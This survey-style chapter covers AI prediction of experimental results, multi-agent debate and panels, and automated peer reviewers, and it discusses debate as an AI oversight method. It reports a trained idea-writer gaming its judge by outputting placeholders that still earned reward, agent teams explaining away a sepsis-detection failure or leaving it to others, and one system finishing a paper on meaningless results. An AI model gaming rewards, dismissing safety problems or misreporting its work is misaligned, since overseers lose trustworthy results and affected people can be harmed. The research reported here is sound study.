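Outcomes in the natural sciences are harder to learn to predict from past results, because no leaderboards list thousands of comparable experiments. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the outcomes of recently published experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The 15 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts were right about 20% of the time. Many questions asked for a number or a written answer, so these figures aren't comparable with accuracy on pairs.

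The experts were, however, much better than the models at judging which of their own predictions to trust. Sehwag and colleagues asked both to rate how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. If an LLM judge in a tournament can't tell its informed verdicts from its guesses, both will move the ratings equally.

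Newer agents with more tools do better. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 combinations of models and software up to eight hours to search the web, run simulations and predict how a set of experiments would rank by measured result. One task was to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction, each with a different base, by how much product they yielded. The paper scored each ranking by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and averages 0 for random ones. On 100 tasks from published papers, average scores ranged from 0.227 to 0.478. If the measurements roughly follow a bell curve, agents with these scores put between 58% and 67% of pairs in the right order.

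Tu and colleagues chose many of these tasks partly because they were hard and avoided experiments with an obvious trend, so agents might score higher on ordinary laboratory questions. The team also added 16 tasks based on unpublished experiments, such as measurements of antibody variants and battery electrolytes, in case agents could find or remember published results. Twelve of the 13 combinations beat random ranking on those tasks too, which is the best evidence so far that language models can partly predict laboratory results.

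Running GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort instead of medium took about five times as long but did not raise its score. In Google's tests, however, Co-Scientist's ratings kept rising with computing time. The tasks differ, since Co-Scientist generates hypotheses as well as ranking them, but the contrast shows why rising ratings need an outside check. Tu and colleagues read some of the unsuccessful runs and found that agents had calculated whatever was easy to simulate, even if it had little influence on the result, or had replaced a good early ranking because of an unverified assumption.

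The agents' rankings also correlated more strongly with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). Adding more judges of this kind would therefore improve a tournament's accuracy only slightly.

### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

The strongest results for AI judgment come from a setting where the model can learn as it goes. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a model works on an open-ended AI research problem by proposing experiments. A separate agent, the same for every participant, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, so programming skill makes little difference. Each participant can use up to 40 hours on a single high-end AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and took the best human attempt at each of the eight tasks as the standard.

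Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. But it did not have to know in advance which idea would work, because a bad experiment used up only some of its budget and the result informed its next choice. Clear feedback seems to be important. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human standard, though four tasks are too few to establish the drop with confidence.

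Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly by asking models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from these runs. A simple baseline is to predict that each experiment will score the same as the one before it. Some error is unavoidable, because repeating an experiment with new random seeds changes its score slightly. The best models' error is about halfway between the baseline's error and this unavoidable error. These models could use the results of earlier experiments in the same run, whereas a judge comparing new hypotheses about ALS usually has no results that closely related.

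These experiments mostly tuned or combined known methods. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and no human submission did either. The experiments did not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving, which is closer to what a scientist wants from a ranked list of hypotheses.

Studies that address this find models weaker, though they don't measure success. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. The study included only pairs on which the researchers felt strongly, so these were the clearer cases. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared more than 90,000 model proposals with what research communities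 went on to publish in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but did much worse on the specific approaches. In political economy, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models could design better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. The first two tests reward agreement with other researchers, so a model with unusual but excellent taste would do badly on them.

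### How much a weak ranking is worth

Even a weak ranking can be useful when there are many ideas to choose from. Suppose a system produces 100 hypotheses whose true quality follows a bell curve. The best will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the ratings have a correlation of r with quality, the top-rated hypothesis will on average be only 2.5 × r standard deviations above average, which is between 0.6 and 1.2 for the correlations that Tu and colleagues measured. Choosing by rating would be much better than choosing at random, but the top-rated hypothesis would usually not be the best one, so a laboratory would do better to test several from the top of the list.

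This calculation assumes that the correlation is the same for new hypotheses as for the experiments in the study, which nobody has shown. Tu and colleagues' agents compared similar candidates, such as variants of one antibody, under a fixed procedure. Ranking drug candidates or reaction conditions is a similar task, but choosing between two explanations of ALS is not. For choices between explanations, the published support for tournament ratings consists mainly of the GPQA result and a small expert survey. Laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's proposals provide little evidence about the ranking unless researchers also test hypotheses that the tournament rated poorly.

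In AI research, models trained on past outcomes clearly help predict which method will score higher, at least in areas close to their training data. But experiments there are often cheap, so the forecast saves less. Forecasts in chemistry, biology and medicine are less reliable, but each one can save weeks of laboratory work, so even a modest correlation is useful.

A judge that can search the literature can assess a hypothesis's novelty more easily than it can predict its success. But Ding and colleagues found a reported method of checking novelty in only 38% of the 24 research systems they examined.

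## Debate and criticism between agents

A language model that reads a proposal once may miss a flaw that it would recognise if another agent pointed it out. Simulated debate is meant to catch such flaws by having agents, or roles played by one model, argue before a verdict is reached. AI scientist systems use three debate designs for different purposes.

In the simplest form of debate, one model plays several experts who discuss an idea and improve it. Co-Scientist's Generation agent writes hypotheses this way, and the discussion has no winner. In a judged debate, two sides argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner, much as in Co-Scientist's matches between top-ranked hypotheses. A panel gives each agent a fixed role, such as optimist or sceptic, and a synthesiser merges their contributions into one document.

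### Panels in research systems

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a system that takes a topic from idea to finished paper and uses a panel of three agents at two points. Before any experiment, an Innovator proposes risky hypotheses, a Pragmatist asks whether they can be tested with the available hardware and time, and a Contrarian looks for weaknesses. A synthesiser then writes two to four hypotheses, each with criteria for testing it and existing methods to compare it with. After the experiments, an Optimist picks out strong findings, a Skeptic questions their statistical significance, and a Methodologist checks whether the work is reproducible and whether test data leaked into training. The synthesiser then separates supported claims from unsupported ones before the writing starts.

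Liu and colleagues ran the system on ten topics with and without the panels, three times per topic, and kept the best paper each time. Without the panels, the average score fell from 5.62 to 4.25 out of 10, and the number of papers scoring at least 5 fell from three to one. Removing any other single component lowered quality less. But removing the panels also removed their model calls, and no version in this test used those calls for something else, such as separate drafts. The result is a reason to keep the panels, but it doesn't show that the discussion itself helps.

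*TianJi An autonomous AI meteorologist for discovering physical mechanisms in atmospheric science* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which researcher agents with different specialties look up papers and each propose a hypothesis. In later rounds, they criticize one another's hypotheses. An agent whose hypothesis was criticized speaks first and decides which objections to accept and which to rebut. A host agent scores every hypothesis after each round, and a chief scientist agent makes the final choice.

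Zhang and colleagues tried this on one question, why typhoons suddenly change course, with three agents and six rounds. The agents' scores rose, in one case from 33 to 38, and levelled off near the maximum from the third round. The researchers regard this as strong proof that the agents converged on a good hypothesis. But the host assigned the scores, and the agents used them to revise their hypotheses, so the rise may only show that the agents learned to produce hypotheses that the host scores highly.

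TianJi's rebuttals stop once it has a hypothesis, although critics might be more useful later. The system can test hypotheses by running a weather model, and in one case it tested whether dry soil strengthens the pool of cold air beneath a squall line. In the simulation, the pool's temperature deficit was 20.4% smaller over dry soil than in the control run, but Zhang and colleagues report that the result strongly supports the hypothesis that dry soil strengthens the pool.

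*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) uses a panel of agents to train a model that writes research ideas. The panel sees a research question, the abstract of a published paper that answered it, and the model's idea. Two Analysts compare the idea with the method in the abstract and respond to each other. An Evaluator reads the exchange and gives a reward of 1 if the idea matches the published paper's core contribution and 0 if it doesn't.

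Mistaken rewards are especially harmful here because the model learns to produce whatever earns them. At one stage it wrote placeholders such as "the answer part" instead of the idea. An earlier judge, which was given the abstract, filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found a good match and gave the reward.

A judge consisting of a single model call had a precision of 0.85 on 177 cases that seven experts had labelled, meaning that 15% of the ideas it rewarded did not deserve it. Precision rose to 0.906 with one Analyst and to 1.00 with the full panel. However, precision doesn't measure how many good ideas a judge rejects, so a judge can raise it just by being stricter. Salimi and colleagues also tried more than fifty prompts and measured each change on the same 177 cases, so tuning probably explains part of the perfect score. The panel also has an answer to compare the idea with,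 while a judge of a new hypothesis does not.

### Why debate might find the truth

The theoretical case for debate comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most useful true information, and each agent tries only to win. The paper's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the best strategy.

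"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears most of the arguments about either place. But if Alice had a better objection, she would have used it, so a single line of argument between strong opponents is evidence about the arguments they left out.

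Debate can also let a judge check an answer that it could not have worked out itself. Suppose one debater, Alice, says that there are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. She must also give the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

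Irving and colleagues state this more generally in the language of complexity theory. Let H(q, x, y) be the judge's verdict on question q after Alice says x and Bob replies y. Alice can win if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true

and longer debates add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". Without an opponent, a judge who can only do quick calculations can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once someone has found them. With perfect players and enough rounds, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

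Debate needs a judge who follows the argument even when it contradicts what they already believe, and an opponent who can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how an opponent can fail to find it: a debater splits an argument into many steps, one of which is false, but working out which one would take too much computation for either side. The dispute also has to narrow to a single point, but Irving and colleagues warn that many judgements combine several lines of evidence, as the case for a hypothesis about ALS probably would.

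The agents also need access to the facts that would settle the debate. In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, two agents argued about handwritten digits by revealing single pixels to a simple classifier, whose accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels. Neither agent could fake a pixel. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody reveals the coin. Debate about a new ALS hypothesis has the same problem, because nobody has run the experiment that would test it.

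Finally, the theory assumes that players perform at or near their best. *TRACE* (2026) notes that the theory's guarantees do not extend to ordinary discussions among language models, which are what the panels in AI scientist systems hold.

### Discussion or voting

In most experiments on debate among language models, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own for a few rounds and then vote. There is no judge, and the agents are not assigned sides. These groups usually beat a single agent, but voting alone could explain the improvement.

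If five agents each independently choose the right one of two possible answers 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. Voting favours the more common answer, so it lowers accuracy on questions that the agents usually get wrong.

| Number of agents | Majority right if each agent is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each agent is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 60% | 40% |
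| **3** | 65% | 35% |
| **5** | 68% | 32% |
| **11** | 75% | 25% |

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of voting from that of discussion on seven benchmarks. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, voting without discussion was right 76.9% of the time on average. When all five agents discussed the question first, accuracy was 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five. A single agent scored 72%. But voting's lead came from two tests of arithmetic and school mathematics, and two rounds of discussion did slightly better on the other five tests. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting beat two rounds of discussion on five of the seven.

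Choi and colleagues explain this by treating an agent's belief as an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer. An urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. Whenever the agent reads an answer, it adds a ball of that colour. Now suppose five agents have identical urns and each reads all five answers, including its own. On average three of the answers are right, so the urn ends up with nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. In general, if an urn has S balls, a share p of them right, and the agent reads n answers from peers with the same belief, the expected new share is

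(pS + pn) / (S + n) = p

Luck can raise or lower the share in a particular discussion. It rises to 73% if all five answers are right and falls to 47% if only one is. But the average share across discussions stays the same, however many rounds the agents go through. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

Discussion can even make the vote less accurate. In this example, a vote among five agents is right 68.3% of the time if they vote immediately and 67.5% of the time if they discuss the question for one round first. Each agent is as accurate as before, but they have all read the same five answers, so their mistakes coincide more often.

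The proof assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them, and that an agent's peers are on average as likely to be right as the agent itself. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a theory based on different assumptions, under which discussion can beat a vote. But in Choi and colleagues' experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the urn model predicts. When the researchers used the known correct answers to lock an agent's answer as soon as it was right, group accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%. A method that didn't require knowing the correct answers, nudging agents towards the majority's answer, reached 76.3%, slightly below a plain vote.

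Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) made a similar comparison with 23 small models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. Three agents that discuss a question for three rounds produce nine answers, so the fair comparison is a vote among nine separate answers. Over four tasks, discussion averaged 84.4%, the nine-answer vote 84.8% and a single agent 80.4%. Discussion used 3.4 times as much text, mostly because the agents had to reread one another's messages. Nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange.

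Giving the agents contrasting personas lowered accuracy to 81.9%. The personas were deliberately strange, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, so the result may not apply to roles such as Skeptic or Methodologist. In Choi and colleagues' tests, agents with roles such as doctor and psychologist did slightly better on medical questions when they discussed them than when they voted.

A panel that writes a hypothesis can't simply vote, because free text has no majority. A tournament match, however, ends in a choice between two hypotheses, so a designer could replace the debate with a vote among several separate verdicts. A debate-based tournament would need to outperform that vote.

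### Where debate has helped

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, work out what a discussion has to do to beat a vote. It can rescue questions on which some agent has the right answer but the majority is wrong. It can solve questions that every agent first got wrong. And it can spoil questions on which the majority was right. The gain over voting is

H × R + N × I − V × L

where H, N and V are the shares of these three kinds of question, R is the share of H that the discussion rescues, I the share of N that it solves, and L the share of V that it spoils. If the vote is right on 70% of questions, and the rest divide equally between H and N, then a discussion that rescues 40% of H, solves 5% of N and spoils 5% of V gains about 3 points. If it spoils 10% of V, the gain disappears.

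Discussion is therefore most useful when the agents start with different answers and can recognise the right one. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-4B, discussion averaged 74.8%, against 71.6% for a vote among 20 answers. Most of that lead comes from a test of 60 questions on morality, and the lead averages only 0.8 points over the other seven tests.

Giving more weight to confident answers can help agents recognise right ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that this makes beliefs drift towards the truth, provided that confident answers are more likely to be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result by training agents to criticise answers more accurately. Confidence may not be a reliable guide for new hypotheses, since the models that Sehwag and colleagues tested could not identify which of their own predictions were reliable.

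Debate has also helped when the debaters knew something that the judge did not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters had read, and debate made them more accurate. It did not help when the judge had the same information as the debaters, even if the debaters were more capable. But agents in one system can usually read the same files, which works better than telling one another about them. *PACE* (2026) cites a comparison across 15 models in which a single agent with all the information was right 80.7% of the time, while groups with the information divided among them were right 30.1% of the time. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) proves that ideal debaters can at best pool what they know, so they can't do better than one agent that has all their information.

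A critic that is better than the judge at finding errors can help even when both see the same material. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weak models to judge whether stronger models had solved programming problems and logic puzzles correctly. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. The improvement came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, because the critic gave them something to check, such as an input on which a program fails.

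In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the solutions less often after seeing the critic's opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but Elasky and colleagues suggest that before using a critic, developers test whether it spots errors better than the judge and whether the judge will verify what it says. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique may help about as much as a full debate.

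People may benefit more from debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. The accuracy of human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, still only modestly above 50%. It did not rise when a single model argued for one answer. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models started out much more accurate than the human judges, so they had less room to improve.

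Carro and colleagues also had several AI judges deliberate. On panels of identical models, minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often than minority judges who were wrong corrected theirs. On mixed panels, the opposite happened. If a lone reviewer agent finds a real flaw, other agents running on the same model may therefore persuade it to drop the criticism.

The format of the exchange may matter too. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better when two models worked through their disagreement together than when they argued as opponents, but stronger judges did about 3% worse.

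### When no agent checks the whole

Criticism also fails when every agent assumes that a problem is someone else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on this data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the teams, a manager divided the work among eight coders.

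With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Peer review did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried three arrangements, in which the coders reviewed one another, each coder had a reviewer, or the manager reviewed everything. They also told reviewers to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

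A language model then read the transcripts to see what the agents did. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they noticed. Some agents explained the problem away or left it to others. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference. Social psychologists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, and have studied it in bystanders who don't help in an emergency.

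The most effective remedy made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file, and had the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Together, these measures raised the teams' safety score by 32 points on average. Making one coder responsible without the specification raised it by 26 points, but the gain varied more between models.

On a second task, a news recommender, the gaps were smaller (3 to 17 points) and the three behaviours explained them less well. All the models were Anthropic's. The safety score also reflects a choice between two goals, and Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the one to aim for. Still, failing to run and inspect the finished program is a clear lapse that could easily occur in research.

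AutoResearchClaw had a lapse of this kind when comparing how different forms of cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model will do on new data, perform on small samples. In a fully automatic run, all eight forms gave identical results with zero bias, so there was nothing to compare, but the system finished the paper anyway. The panels did not prevent this. Neither did a separate check that the paper's numbers came from real runs, because the zeros were real outputs. In another run, a human adviser told the system to check whether the forms gave different results, and that experiment did find differences. Over ten topics, human advice at six decision points raised the average score from 4.03 to 7.27, a bigger difference than the panels made, although the two tests used different procedures.

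### What human critics bring

Human critics often have their own data. A rival laboratory may already have tried the experiment and failed, or may have samples in which the effect doesn't appear. A Contrarian that runs on the same model as the Innovator and reads the same papers can only reinterpret them. Designers can change this by letting critics run their own tests, as Research City does with its "skeptic" agents.

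Human critics also earn credit for exposing important errors and lose their colleagues' attention if they keep raising bad objections. A Skeptic agent objects because it is prompted to, so it always produces objections but has no incentive to look for the most important one. A TianJi agent that rejects a sound rebuttal risks at most a lower score from the host. However, personal stakes also lead people to defend a theory long after the evidence has turned against it, and an agent has no career invested in its hypothesis.

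Instructions alone may produce in agents some of the effects that stakes have on people. Among Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, those with a responsible coder were more likely to test the finished program and fix the problems they found, even though the coder had no reputation to protect.

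## Automated reviewers and how closely they match human ones

Automated reviewers of finished papers have more information than critics of untested hypotheses, because a paper includes a method, results and an argument that connects them. They are also easier to test, because some conferences publish their decisions and reviews. How well they compare with human reviewers depends on whether they have to accept or reject a paper, rank it against others, or find its faults.

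### The reviewer in The AI Scientist

The best-known automated reviewer is part of The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers. A program extracts the text from a paper's PDF and passes it to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. The prompt includes the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines and a statement that the model is reviewing for a prestigious conference. The model fills in a form with scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, a confidence level, strengths and weaknesses, and a decision to accept or reject.

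The system repeats this step five times with the same model and prompt, so the reviews differ only because the model's output is partly random. In a sixth call, the same model acts as area chair. It receives all five reviews, writes a meta-review and makes the final decision. Its prompt contains the reviews and the guidelines but not the paper, so it can't check disputed points against the text.

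In a small test by Lu and colleagues, combining five reviews raised balanced accuracy from 0.72 to 0.77, a difference well within the margin of error. The automated reviewer doesn't search the literature, look at the figures, or see the code and experiment logs.

Lu and colleagues use the automated reviewer's scores to compare versions of The AI Scientist that write papers with different language models and different numbers of experiments. Human reviewers could make the same comparison, but they would need to read a new batch of papers after every change.

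### Similar accuracy, different errors

Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer by comparing its decisions with ICLR's on two sets of papers. The first contained 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which o4-mini may have seen in training along with their outcomes. The second contained papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended. The figures for human reviewers come from the duplicated NeurIPS papers that Beygelzimer and colleagues studied.

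| | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human committees, NeurIPS 2021** | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| **Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 papers** | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| **Automated reviewer, 2025 papers** | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

Sakana AI concluded that the reviewer "matches human performance". It does on balanced accuracy, but only because its errors and the human committees' errors, though different in kind, happen to have the same average. The committees missed about half of the good papers, while the automated reviewer finds most of the good ones but also accepts about half of the bad ones.

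Suppose a conference receives 100 papers, of which 20 deserve acceptance. At its 2025 error rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 17 of the good papers (0.83 × 20) and about 42 of the bad ones (0.52 × 80). Reviewers with the human error rates would accept about 10 good papers and 14 bad ones. Fewer than three in ten of the papers the automated reviewer accepts would be good, compared with about four in ten for the human reviewers.

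Its rejections are more reliable. The software would reject 41 papers, including 3 good ones, while the human reviewers would reject 76, including 10 good ones. It could therefore be a useful first filter, discarding some weak papers before people read the rest. It is less suited to certifying the output of an AI scientist system, especially if most of that output is poor. If only 5 of the 100 papers were good, it would accept 4 good ones and 49 bad ones.

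The reviewer's leniency depends partly on its instructions. When Lu and colleagues told the model to reject papers if it was unsure, the false positive rate fell from 0.45 to 0.18 and the false negative rate rose from 0.15 to 0.41. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, and the errors looked much more like those of human committees. When told to accept papers if it was unsure, the model accepted every good paper and 88% of the bad ones. These were small tests, and Lu and colleagues kept the original prompt because neither instruction improved the overall results much. For a system that screens its own papers, the stricter version seems the better choice.

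Sakana AI also cites the reviewer's F1 score, which was 0.67 on the 2025 papers, compared with 0.49 for the human committees. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that are good with the share of good papers that are accepted. It tends to be higher when more of the papers are good, and ICLR accepted about 44% of the 2025 set, while the first NeurIPS committee accepted 27% of its papers. Accepting every paper in the 2025 set would give an F1 score of 0.61, so the reviewer's higher score is not evidence that it reviews better than people.

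The human and automated figures also come from different conferences, years and papers, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. In addition, some ICLR reviewers used AI to help write their reviews. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews in 2024 were written this way, so the automated reviewer may agree with ICLR's decisions partly because other language models influenced them.

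An earlier version of the reviewer had the opposite fault. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reported that a reviewer based on GPT-4o was about as accurate as humans on 500 papers from ICLR 2022. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent study, tested the reviewer on ten human-written papers. It rejected nine, including four that human reviewers had accepted, and accepted one that they had rejected. Ten papers are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result was worse than the published accuracy would suggest.

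### Ranking papers instead of accepting them

Newer models still differ in how leniently they rate papers, so an "accept" on its own may reflect the model's leniency more than the paper's quality. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared six AI reviewers on the same 150 papers. The most lenient rated 99% of them a weak accept or better, and the strictest 7%. ICLR accepted 27.4% of its submissions that year.

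A conference could avoid this problem by ignoring the verdicts and accepting the papers that a model ranks highest. The best recent models seem to rank papers well, at least by the standard of a single human reviewer. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) examined 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027 and found that one reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the average of two others. On a sample of 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, while a third human reviewer had 0.23. GPT-6 Astra had 0.32 on another sample, where the human reviewer had 0.14.

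These models can predict other reviewers' opinions better than another reviewer can. This is useful, but it favors typical opinions over those of a specialist who notices what everyone else has missed.

An automated reviewer's accuracy also depends on whether it gives a rating or a percentile, which places a paper relative to others. On ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions, GPT-6 Astra's ratings were no better than chance at separating accepted papers from rejected ones, with an AUC of 0.51, while its percentiles reached 0.72. Gemini 4 Argon reached 0.84 with ratings and 0.92 with percentiles. Those decisions had been public for months, so a recent model's training data may have included some of them. The comparison on ICLR 2027 papers avoids this problem.

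Earlier AI reviews predicted decisions less well than human ones. Baumann and colleagues looked at 8,015 papers from ICLR 2026 that had at least one human review and at least one that a detection program had classified as AI-generated. The average human score predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for the average AI score. However, area chairs saw both kinds of review and may have paid less attention to those that looked machine-written, so the lower figure may be only partly due to the quality of the AI reviews.

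Hypothesis tournaments need to find the few best candidates, and the evidence on whether automated reviewers can do this is less encouraging. Camelo-Guerrero (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 300 papers from ICLR 2026: 100 rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 selected for talks, known as orals. All three models could tell accepted papers from rejected ones, but none could tell orals from posters. Human ratings did differ between orals and posters, which is partly to be expected because they helped decide which papers became orals. The NeurIPS committees that chose independently barely agreed on the best papers, so there may not be a clear human standard for software to match.

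### The workshop test

In the most independent test of The AI Scientist's own papers, Lu and colleagues submitted three of them to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, with lower standards for acceptance. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", encouraged papers about methods that had failed and accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

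People chose which papers to submit. Two of the papers came from a pool of 25 ideas and the third from a pool of 136. For the three chosen ideas, the team selected among 30 experimental attempts and 37 drafts. They checked that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and tested what it was supposed to, and that the formatting was correct. No one edited the papers. The test therefore shows what The AI Scientist can produce with human selection, not in a typical run.

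The workshop's reviewers knew that 3 of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave scores of 6, 7 and 6 to one of the three, which described a failed attempt to help neural networks generalise to new combinations of familiar elements. Its average of 6.33 was above the typical acceptance threshold and put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell below the threshold.

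Lu and colleagues had agreed in advance with the organisers to withdraw any successful paper. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted this one. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that they held no meta-review, so they could in theory still have rejected it. The team also reviewed the three papers itself and judged none good enough for the main conference. Among other faults, one paper credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong researcher.

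The automated reviewer initially rated all three papers below the bar for a conference. When Lu and colleagues adjusted its prompt to workshop standards, it rated one above the bar, the same one the human reviewers had favoured. That is a good sign, but picking one of the three at random would have matched their choice a third of the time.

### Why the quality trend is weaker evidence

Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with models released between 2023 and mid-2025 and found that the automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers produced with newer models. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Sakana AI calls this trend a "clear scaling law" and expects future versions to be much better.

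Newer models probably write better papers, but these scores are weaker evidence of that than the workshop result. The workshop's reviewers had no part in building the system, while the automated reviewer is a component of it that Lu and colleagues validated on human-written papers. In such papers, clear writing and a complete layout often go together with careful research, because the same person is responsible for both. A new language model might raise the scores by improving the writing without improving the research.

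Some of the improvement was probably in presentation. Lu and colleagues mention that GPT-4o, one of the older models, struggled with LaTeX, the language used to typeset the papers, and failed to complete many papers. The reviewer also has difficulty noticing errors in the experiments because it doesn't see the code. In the outside test of the earlier version, the reviewer raised some valid objections to AI-written papers but didn't notice missing sections and flawed experimental results.

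The average scores also came from only three research ideas per model. Blind human reviews of papers by older and newer models would more reliably measure how much of the trend is due to better research.

### AI reviews at human conferences

Several conferences have tried AI reviews of human-written papers, usually without letting software decide which papers to accept. The largest trial was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference with more than 30,000 initial submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper. The reviews were clearly labelled as AI-generated, contained no score or recommendation, and did not replace any human review.

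The AAAI system did more than The AI Scientist's reviewer does. It examined a paper in five stages, covering story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and could search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

In 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, authors and programme committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was 0.67 points on a five-point scale, for finding technical errors. AI reviews also scored higher for raising new points and suggesting improvements. They scored worse on the other three criteria, as they overemphasised minor issues, made more technical errors and gave slightly more unhelpful advice. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance.

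The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from software. Only the human reviews had scores that could lead to a paper's rejection, which may have made authors more critical of the human reviewers. Authors did prefer the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. Nearly half said it had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and nearly half said it had missed problems a human would probably have caught.

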